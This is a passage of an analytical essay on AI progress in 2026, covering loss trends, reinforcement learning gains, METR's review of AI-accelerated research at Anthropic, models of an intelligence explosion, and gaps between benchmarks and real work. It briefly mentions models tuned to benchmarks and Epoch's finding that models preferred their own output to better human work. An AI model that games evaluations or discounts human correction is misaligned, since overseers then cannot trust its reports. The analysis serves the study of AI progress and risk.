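A rough calculation with the 2022 scaling law supports the same conclusion. The floor for OpenAI's code is unknown, but it must be below 0.68 if the company expects to reach that level. With a floor of 0.50, the distance above it shrank from 0.41 to 0.26, which would take about 19 times as much compute with unchanged methods. With a floor of 0.65, it would take about 270 times as much. Compute that grows fivefold a year increases about 280 times in three and a half years. This is only a plausibility check, because the exponent may well differ for code and for newer models. Still, it suggests that the flat years were at least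 as unusual as the fall after them.

Larger runs can't explain the break without a backlog of idle chips. At a given distance above its floor, loss falls at a speed proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which compute grows each year. A sevenfold speed-up from compute alone would require yearly growth to rise from fivefold to $5^7$, or about 78,000-fold. A company could grow its compute at close to that rate only briefly, by putting idle chips to use.

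Better methods probably contributed, since Brockman was talking about research and not just hardware. The improvements need not have been dramatic, and Raschka mentions routine work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. He would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates, which would be the best way to separate the effect of methods from that of scale. If the newer models lay on the same curve as the old ones, larger runs would be enough to explain the fall. If they lay well below it, methods must have improved.

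AI may also have helped, as Davidson believes it has at Anthropic, but there is less public evidence that it helped with OpenAI's pretraining. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests he did not think it had already happened.

Catching up explains most of what outsiders can see, so the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog, but there is no sign of a slowdown yet. Mowshowitz says the internal model in OpenAI's chart is another step better than GPT-6.2. Cotra and Denain left that model out of their fit.

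### Why other measures show no break

Neither the ECI nor METR's similar index changed pace in early 2026, though both should have sped up if base models suddenly improved much faster. In a research note on 5 December, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich offered a possible explanation. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as the intermediate steps they write before answering. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes, and both indexes let models write at length.

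Suppose, as a made-up example, that the index rises 15 points every year. In 2025, 3 of those points come from better base models and 12 from better use of output. In 2026, 10 come from better base models and 5 from better use of output. The loss curve would then bend sharply even though the index kept rising in a straight line.

The explanation requires one source of progress to slow down just as the other speeds up by about the same amount. That would be quite a coincidence, although a company with limited staff and chips might produce it by moving them from one stage of training to the other. METR could test the idea by running old and new models with the same tight limit on output. If the idea is right, scores under that limit should bend upwards in early 2026. Until someone runs this test, the loss records are weak evidence that overall capability is accelerating.

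### How reinforcement learning raises capability at the same loss

Models with similar pretraining losses can differ widely in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If these are points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as they appear to be, the difference equals about 16 months of progress at the 16.6 points a year that Epoch has measured at the frontier. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

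The loss doesn't reflect this because developers measure it on the base model, before RL starts. It also averages over single tokens, while a hard task depends on a long chain of steps. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time finishes the whole chain 12% of the time. If RL teaches it to check its work and raises its success rate per step to 98%, it finishes 67% of the time, but the base model's loss is unchanged. Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale RL brought big gains on the ECI and almost no change in loss.

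Ivanov tried to measure how common such gains are. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its base model. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress did not come from lower loss. The share could be different at the leading companies, for instance because makers of open models can train on the answers of stronger closed ones, which may make their later training unusually productive.

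Part of the gain from reinforcement learning (RL) may be temporary. RL began as a tiny share of training compute, so developers could increase it much faster than their total budgets. If its share rises from 1% to 50%, RL compute grows 50-fold even if the total budget stays the same. From 50%, its share can at most double, and after that RL compute can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

Nesov thinks RL compute had nearly caught up with pretraining compute in xAI's Grok 4 and possibly in GPT-5, and that this catch-up plausibly caused the faster growth in METR's time horizons. If so, RL moved the older trend forward by less than a year and did not make it permanently steeper. Epoch AI is more cautious about the cause, because within the same few months developers used more RL, models began to write out their reasoning, and models used more computing power to answer each question.

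A comparison between companies supports the idea that the acceleration was a single catch-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread running since 2024, notes that the rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024 and that OpenAI's models accounted for the change. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. If new causes of acceleration kept appearing, the frontier should by now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has sped up only once. Anthropic's speed-up could come from the same large-scale RL, adopted a year later, though METR attributes most of it to AI's help with research.

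The catch-up has already lasted longer than some people expected. The steeper ECI trend has been roughly straight since 2024, and horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026. The forum post that predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 could still be right, since that period has a year left. Outsiders can't tell how much further the catch-up can go, because the leading companies don't publish how they divide their compute between pretraining and RL.

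## Is AI speeding up its own development?

A chip shortage won't necessarily slow AI down if AI finds better ways to use existing chips. AI already does much of the coding in AI research. If that work leads to better models, those models can do more research and help produce still better ones. This loop might keep accelerating until AI far exceeds human ability, an outcome called an intelligence explosion, or it might boost progress temporarily and then fade.

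### A simple model of the loop

Let $S$ be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work developers get from a fixed amount of compute. Let $Q$ be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. If both start at 1, a simple model is

$$S = Q^r$$

The exponent $r$, called the returns parameter, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Ideas get harder to find in this model because each doubling of $Q$ takes twice as much new effort as the one before.

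Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Once the software is twice as efficient, the same chips do twice as much research each month. But the next doubling of efficiency needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much new effort as the last one, so it takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

times as long. This ratio is below 1 when $r$ is above 1, and above 1 when $r$ is below 1. The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first one takes six months.

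| Doubling of software efficiency | $r=0.5$ | $r=1$ | $r=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 12 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Third | 24 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Fourth | 48 | 6 | 2.1 |
| Fifth | 96 | 6 | 1.5 |
| All five | 15.5 years | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |

With $r=2$, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 20 months. That can't happen, so $r$ would have to fall at some point as methods approached their limits. Small differences in $r$ near 1 also lead to very different results eventually. The tenth doubling takes 12 months if $r$ is 0.9 and 3.4 months if $r$ is 1.1.

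Evidence that AI has made research faster is evidence that the feedback loop has started, but not that the returns parameter $r$ is above 1, as it must be for the loop to sustain itself. If AI suddenly made research effort four times as large, software would at first improve four times as fast whatever the value of $r$. Progress would accelerate further or fade only later, depending on whether $r$ is above or below 1.

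### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI has started speeding up its own development comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not try out the unreleased models.

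METR's main published measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate of a doubling, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, is based on all its evidence and applies only to well-specified tasks.

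The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL late, which could also explain the difference. Epoch AI dates the industry's acceleration to April 2024, so if Anthropic sped up later, its baseline would be slower than the industry's and its speed-up would look larger.

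METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the effects of each cause add together, 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9 means that AI's help alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The estimate for all developers would give about 1.3.

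Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80%, along with estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, saying they could help competitors. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published scores. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

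Public statements can leave out important details about how much AI is speeding up AI research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in its private report was just below 2, and that the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define "dramatically accelerated progress". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

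METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Fast progress appeals to investors, but it was also awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down.

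### Faster research or a bigger model?

Anthropic's scores might have risen partly because it introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its existing Opus models. A larger model can raise scores once without making later progress any faster. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and progress about 1.6 times as fast after it, which fitted the scores quite well.

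With only one year of data, it is hard to tell whether a larger rise comes entirely from a faster pace or partly from a one-time jump. Suppose the index used to rise 15 points a year and has just risen 29. Its pace may have increased to 29 points a year, or it may have increased to 24 with a one-time jump of 5. If the pace holds, the index will rise another 29 points next year in the first case and 24 in the second.

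Some evidence supports a jump. Anthropic said that people had made the advances behind Mythos without much help from the AI models of the time. But the scores of newer internal models show that a jump can't be the whole explanation, although Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that it was. METR's finding about training compute also counts against a jump caused by a much larger training run, unless the finding refers only to how fast compute was growing after the jump, as dprkay thinks it might.

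Hiring is another possible cause. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a "non-AI factor" whose details Anthropic redacted. dprkay concludes that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. This is close to METR's view, and the remaining dispute is mostly about timing. The timing matters because a rise from 1.5 to 2 times the old rate within a year would suggest that the feedback loop is getting stronger, whereas a single increase followed by a steady pace would not.

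### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling research labour. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Her calculation counts both better methods and more training compute as sources of progress. Suppose each used to supply half. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because their contribution must rise from 0.5 to 1.5 while compute's stays at 0.5.

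Finding better methods also takes two inputs, labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $C$. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally:

$$\text{rate of improvement in methods} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}$$

With the same computing power, improving methods three times as fast takes nine times the labour, the top of Cotra's range of four to nine. She raises her estimate for today to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. This would be like every researcher doing ten days' work each day.

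The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation gives a 1.8-fold speedup in methods and about a threefold increase in labour.

Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, as shown by the programmers who felt faster while working more slowly. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

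Output data are a little better. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this plausibly makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate allows for a tenfold gain but doesn't imply one, and it depends on the extra code being about as useful as the old code.

### A trial with two models

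METR used to measure such gains by comparing people who had AI with people who didn't, but this has become difficult. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who refused were probably the ones AI helped most, so the trial likely underestimated the benefit. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

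METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model extra training. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

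Random assignment is the main strength of the pilot's design. In ordinary use, keen or skilled people may choose the newer model, and their enthusiasm or skill then looks like the model's contribution. Random assignment prevents this self-selection, although in a small group chance can still put more of the better programmers on one side.

The result also covers only one task, and that task suits AI unusually well. A script's running time is easy to measure, and AI is strongest where it can check its own work quickly. Choosing which experiment to run is a very different task, so the pilot can't show that research as a whole became 1.8 times as fast.

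Even for this task, the speed-up of 1.8 may exaggerate how much better Fable 5 is, because a small lead saves a lot of time when further improvements are hard to find. Suppose that Opus 4.6 users cut the script's running time by 50% in the first 4.4 hours and by only two more percentage points in the rest of the day. Fable 5 users would then produce the same speed-up if they had cut it by 52% at 4.4 hours.

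The pilot also doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. If Opus 4.6 already made people three times as fast, Fable 5 would make them about 5.5 times as fast. For Fable 5 to reach Cotra's tenfold figure, Opus 4.6 would already have to make people 5.5 times as fast. METR describes the note as unpolished, and it is mainly useful as a test of the method. Repeating the pilot with each new model on many tasks, including some where people have to choose the problem, could show whether gains are growing.

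### Davidson's three stages

Davidson asks what the Anthropic assessment implies about an intelligence explosion. He splits the loop into three stages:

1. Higher capability supplies more research labour.
2. More labour increases total research effort, which also depends on compute.
3. More research effort raises capability.

The simple model treats the first two stages as perfect, so that doubling software efficiency doubles labour and doubling labour doubles effort. In general, doubling software efficiency might double labour $a$ times, and each doubling of labour might double effort $b$ times. The loop then accelerates at fixed compute only if

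$$a \times b \times r > 1$$

Cotra's square-root rule sets $b$ to one half, so the loop accelerates only if $a \times r$ is above 2. If $a=1$ and $r=1.5$, the loop would fade under this rule, although it would accelerate without it.

Davidson thinks the new evidence most strongly supports the link from capability to labour, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large rise in useful AI labour. He has raised his estimate of the link from labour to total effort only slightly. Some economists had argued that experiments would hold research back almost immediately, so extra labour would achieve little unless compute also grew faster. Their view is hard to reconcile with a doubling of progress without faster growth in compute, but compute could still become a major obstacle once AI supplies far more labour.

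He also thinks research effort improves capabilities a little more than he had believed, because part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier. People who doubt that AI caused the speed-up should raise this estimate more than he does, because if progress got faster without much extra research effort, each unit of effort must have achieved more.

This is a useful way to sort the evidence, but the assessment provides mainly one number, the doubling of pace, and dividing it among the stages depends on METR's uncertain guess that AI caused most of it. Davidson finds strong reason to expect AI to automate its own research sooner, but only moderate reason to expect an explosion after that, which he thinks "could go either way". He thinks that once AI had automated AI research, progress would be two to three times as fast even if the loop didn't accelerate.

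### What could slow the loop

Computing power for experiments is the most obvious limit. Researchers find out whether a new training method works by training models with it, and AI can't replace every such test with reasoning. Under Cotra's square-root rule, ten times the labour makes methods improve 3.2 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes them improve ten times as fast. But if the available chips cap the speed-up at four times, ten times the labour could still bring a speed-up of a little over three, while a hundred times the labour would add little more. Current evidence fits both cases, because researchers have not yet had a hundred times the labour.

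AI labour also uses chips. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that the company's researchers at the 90th percentile of use doubled their spending on AI output between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 a day. If the true cost to the company is a tenth of that, as dprkay supposes, four more doublings would bring it to $12,000 a day per researcher. More efficient agents could delay the problem, but any chip running an AI researcher is unavailable for experiments.

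*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding deserves some weight because METR had access to data that nobody else outside Anthropic has seen. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and a one-year forecast is too short to rule out limits that appear only when AI does nearly all the work.

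Research judgment, the ability to tell which problems and results matter, may currently be the tighter limit. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic researchers described "signs of life". *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval. Hong likewise found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks from the organization's work.

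As long as people have to choose the research directions, additional AI labour mostly carries out their choices faster. This can still help a great deal, because a team can try more ideas. If AI also became good at judging which ideas to pursue, fewer experiments would lead nowhere. That could ease both the reliance on human judgment and the shortage of computing power.

Methods that help only in larger training runs, such as mixture of experts, are a further problem for a loop on fixed compute, because researchers usually estimate the returns to research from years in which compute was growing. If the historical record gives $r=1.4$ but 40% of the gains depended on growing scale, $r$ would be only 0.84 at fixed compute, and the loop would fade instead of accelerating.

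Compute is still growing quickly as companies add chips, which allows larger experiments and methods that need scale. A loop with $r$ below 1 could therefore still contribute to fast progress for years, but the pace would depend on how quickly companies could build data centres as well as on how good their AI researchers had become.

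## Do benchmark scores overstate performance in real work?

Benchmarks overstate how much of a job AI can do on its own, although the best-known comparison makes the gap look larger and better established than it is. On METR's checkable software tasks, the best public models have a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours, meaning they are expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person that long. But OpenAI estimates that in October 2026, agents working without human help completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In mathematics and some big programming projects, AI has achieved more than its test scores suggested.

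### How an accurate score can mislead

Benchmark designers usually write complete instructions, supply every file and choose tasks that a program can grade. A real assignment may depend on last month's meeting, an out-of-date spreadsheet or a colleague's unwritten preferences. Developers sometimes also train models for particular benchmarks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to teaching a student to the SAT, an American university entrance test. Testing on new questions rules out memorised answers, but a model that has practised on thousands of similar questions may still do better on the test than at work.

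Automatic graders can also miss poor quality. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a study of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real problems in open-source software and automatic tests check the fixes. Many of the fixes that passed were not good enough for the projects to accept. Tests can show that code runs correctly, but maintainers also care whether other programmers will understand it.

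A single score also hides uneven abilities. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls models "jagged" because they match experts on many hard tasks but fail others that most people find simple. The unevenness extends to whole fields. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with 166 points against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167, so a software firm choosing by the overall score would have picked the weaker model for its work.

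Finally, a 50% success rate may be too low to be useful. If half of an AI's results are wrong and nothing shows which half, someone has to check them all.

### Naam's comparison

Naam, a writer and technology investor, compared benchmark horizons with company data at 80% success, which is closer to what an employer would want. He used the models' ECI scores to estimate the horizons METR would have found, rather than using METR's direct measurements. His real-work data came from an OpenAI research report and Google's model card for Gemini 4, a document that describes the model and its test results. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-work horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

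Naam's second comparison used an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real-work horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. If the first comparison, which gave ratios of 33 and 41, used the same real-work horizons, its benchmark horizons were a little over six hours.

Naam's first comparison is much more believable. In November, METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours, but at a 50% success rate. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for the best models, their 80% horizon is about 5 hours, roughly 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes and 33 times Google's 9. Those multiples are not far from Naam's first pair of ratios. If his 26.7 hours is meant as an 80% horizon, like the rest of his comparison, most of the 133-fold gap comes from an extrapolation that METR's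 later measurements don't support.

### Are the figures comparable?

OpenAI's data come from *Research acceleration* (2026), a report it published on 18 November. The company had described an earlier version of its method in September, in a report also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier examined researchers' sessions with coding agents and judged whether the agents had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long they would have taken a person, which it also estimated, and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. It updated the method for November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results for work without human intervention:

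| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI and METR may measure task length differently. METR times skilled people who have never seen the project, while a researcher at OpenAI already knows the code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports a small check on METR's own software, in which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates time for an insider, a two-hour task at OpenAI could be a 10- to 36-hour task on METR's scale. This could explain much of Naam's gap even if METR's measurements are right. The gap would still matter to an employer, who saves only the time the insider would have spent.

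OpenAI also doesn't count a task as a success if a person stepped in. In the six months before its September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents completed more than 70% of tasks of that length, with or without help. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble*, writes that agents fail 75% of complex tasks in inference coding, which is writing software that runs finished models. But OpenAI reported that agents completed 25% of these tasks without help, and the other 75% can include tasks they completed after a hint from a researcher.

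Researchers value agents that need such help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, and in interviews, researchers complained about agents' poor research judgment and "AI slop".

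Critics of Naam have also argued that some real tasks are impossible. A file may be missing, or the experiment a researcher asks for may have no chance of working. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its set, but nobody can do that for real work. If 15% of real tasks were impossible, an AI would have to succeed on $0.80/0.85 = 94\%$ of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. On GPT-5's curve, this would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to under 5, while the 50% horizon would fall only from 137 minutes to 88. A fairly small share of impossible tasks could therefore account for a several-fold gap between benchmark and real-work horizons at 80%.

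Google's result of 9 minutes is close to OpenAI's 12 and seems to support it, but the agreement is strong evidence only if the two companies estimate human time and count interventions in similar ways. Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), supports Naam more directly. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's AI research. Some parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

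Anthropic may be ahead, but its published figures aren't enough to tell. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own estimate, the share of the company's AI research led by Claude rose from below 1% in February to 26% by August. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's rate of unaided success. The estimate also relies partly on ratings that Claude produced.

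### Is real work falling further behind?

Naam argues that the gap is widening as well as large. OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. Putting the two bands of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and fitting METR's success curve through them gives these horizons:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
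| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times | 19 months |

OpenAI's real-work horizon at 50% success grew fairly quickly over the seven months, but by less than the 3.8-fold increase implied by METR's 3.6-month doubling time. The 80% horizon hardly grew, which Naam also found in his own comparison from June to October. Agents improved most on longer tasks, which flattened the success curve and limited growth in the 80% horizon.

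The gap in level is also smaller at 50%. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 133 minutes, within the 5- to 18-fold difference between newcomers and insiders.

The 80% figures are much less certain, because they extend a line from tasks of two hours or more down to about 15 minutes. OpenAI warns that changes in the tasks researchers give agents could also distort both growth rates. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code. If researchers assigned only these two kinds of task and raised the share of monitoring from 20% to 50%, average success would rise from 36% to 52% even if the agents didn't improve. Changes in the mix can also lower average success, since people tend to give an agent harder work as they come to trust it.

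OpenAI's data show a substantial gap between benchmarks and real work at both the 50% and 80% success rates. They give some evidence that the gap is widening at 80%, but at 50% the difference in growth is small enough that a change in the mix of tasks could explain it.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested this more directly by giving models tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged them by the standards it applies to people. In the first round, published in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average, according to Hong and colleagues.

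In November, Hong reported on six models, including two new ones. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their ECI scores were almost the same. None of the six met the standard for an employee on any task. They came closest when analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference makes the other problems harder to fix, because an AI that can't recognise better work is unlikely to revise its own.

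A report can meet most of the criteria and still miss the main finding, and then someone has to read both the report and the data to discover what is missing. An average of 82% therefore doesn't mean the AI did 82% of the job. But a worker who falls just short of Epoch's standard could still be useful.

This is the best available test of AI on whole pieces of office work, but it covers one small research organisation. Epoch's staff, who know their own way of working better than any outsider, graded the results by hand. Some of the models' failures may come from lacking context that a new employee would pick up in the first month. That would still be a limitation, though better access to a company's records might fix it without a better model.

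### Easy questions, asked more than once

For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from questions that at least one AI model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when a question counted as solved only if a model got it right repeatedly, including in slightly changed versions.

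The fall shows what kind of mistakes the models made. If they had always failed the same 3% of questions, their score would have stayed at 97% however often they answered. If they instead had an independent 97% chance of success every time, five correct answers in a row would have a probability of

$$0.97^5 \approx 0.86.$$

The results are therefore what we would expect from occasional errors spread over many questions. Such errors are a problem in practice because one successful trial does little to guarantee that the next will succeed.

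Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do and hide how badly it sometimes performs. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. The 86% isn't an estimate of AI's general reliability, because the questions started from known failures. People also get easy questions wrong, so requiring AI to score 100% before it replaces them would be too strict.

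### Programmers with and without AI

People still often cite METR's first trial with programmers to argue that AI's benefits are imaginary. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers chose 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

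The trial was good evidence about the AI models of early 2025, when the longest time horizon on METR's tasks was about an hour. It also tested AI with the developers who were hardest to help, because they already knew where everything was in their code.

METR ran a second trial later in 2025 and reported the results in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR still thinks newer models speed developers up materially, and probably by more than these estimates, because the developers who refused to take part were likely those AI helped most. It is therefore wrong to cite the first trial's 19% slowdown as a fact about today's AI.

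### Achievements beyond the tests

AI has also done things that no benchmark score would have led people to expect. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The problem is to determine whether the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow always have smooth solutions. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026) reports that the model took 88 hours. Claude Fable 5.2, a public model, solved two open problems in theoretical physics, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

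Benchmarks can't measure progress on famous open problems well. FrontierMath's hardest tier is already saturated, so it can't distinguish models that have just reached its level from models that can also solve those problems. Benchmarks also usually limit how long a model may work and how many attempts it gets, while a company that wants a famous proof can pay for days of computing.

These successes are also a selected sample, because laboratories announce the problems their models solve and few publish the ones their models failed to solve. A solved problem shows that the model has the ability, but not how often it would succeed on other problems of similar difficulty.

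Large software rewrites are a second example. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how he moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. One engineer supervising Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of this work with a team's support. He put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

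A team-year is thousands of hours of work, far beyond METR's time horizon of 27 hours. But METR doesn't count a job as one long task if people can easily split it up, and a rewrite splits into many files. An engineer was also there to notice when agents went wrong. The project therefore doesn't show that the true time horizon is a hundred times longer. Still, a manager who sees a horizon of 27 hours could easily think such a project was impossible for AI, when AI can already do it under supervision.

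Public scores also lag behind the best existing models. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). If an internal model is six months ahead and horizons double every 3.6 months, its horizon is about three times as long as that of the best public model. This gap matters for judging how far AI has come, though ordinary customers can't use an unreleased model.

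### Which work does each side's evidence cover?

How easily people can check the result explains much of the difference between these findings. Suppose a task takes a person $T$ hours and checking an AI's attempt takes $c$ hours. If the AI succeeds with probability $p$ and the person redoes every failure, the person's expected time is

$$c + (1-p)T.$$

This is less than $T$ only when $p > c/T$. At a 25% success rate, as for inference code at OpenAI, the AI saves time only if checking its work takes less than a quarter as long as doing the work. The formula assumes that the checker catches every failure and that a failed attempt is worthless. If a person can quickly repair a failed attempt, using the AI would take less time than the formula predicts.

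A computer can check a formal proof with almost no human effort, so an AI can fail many times with little expense beyond computing. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one correct proof. Rewriting an existing program has some of the same advantages, because the old program shows what the new one should do and its tests catch many mistakes.

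Mathematical arguments are harder to check when they aren't formal. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. A computer would have rejected a formal proof containing that error.

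Epoch's tasks are at the other extreme. To tell whether a research plan has missed the best idea, an expert must think about the problem almost as hard as if planning the project alone. METR's tasks that need judgment are similar, and models have also done less well on them. OpenAI's data include both kinds of work, and even in August high-level planning was only a tiny share of its agents' output.

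Almost all of this evidence comes from software, mathematics and research organisations. Teachers, lawyers and sales staff also do work that is slow to check, so Epoch's results are probably a better guide to their jobs than a solved mathematical problem. But nobody has measured the gap between benchmark scores and real work in those jobs nearly as carefully as OpenAI has in its own laboratory.

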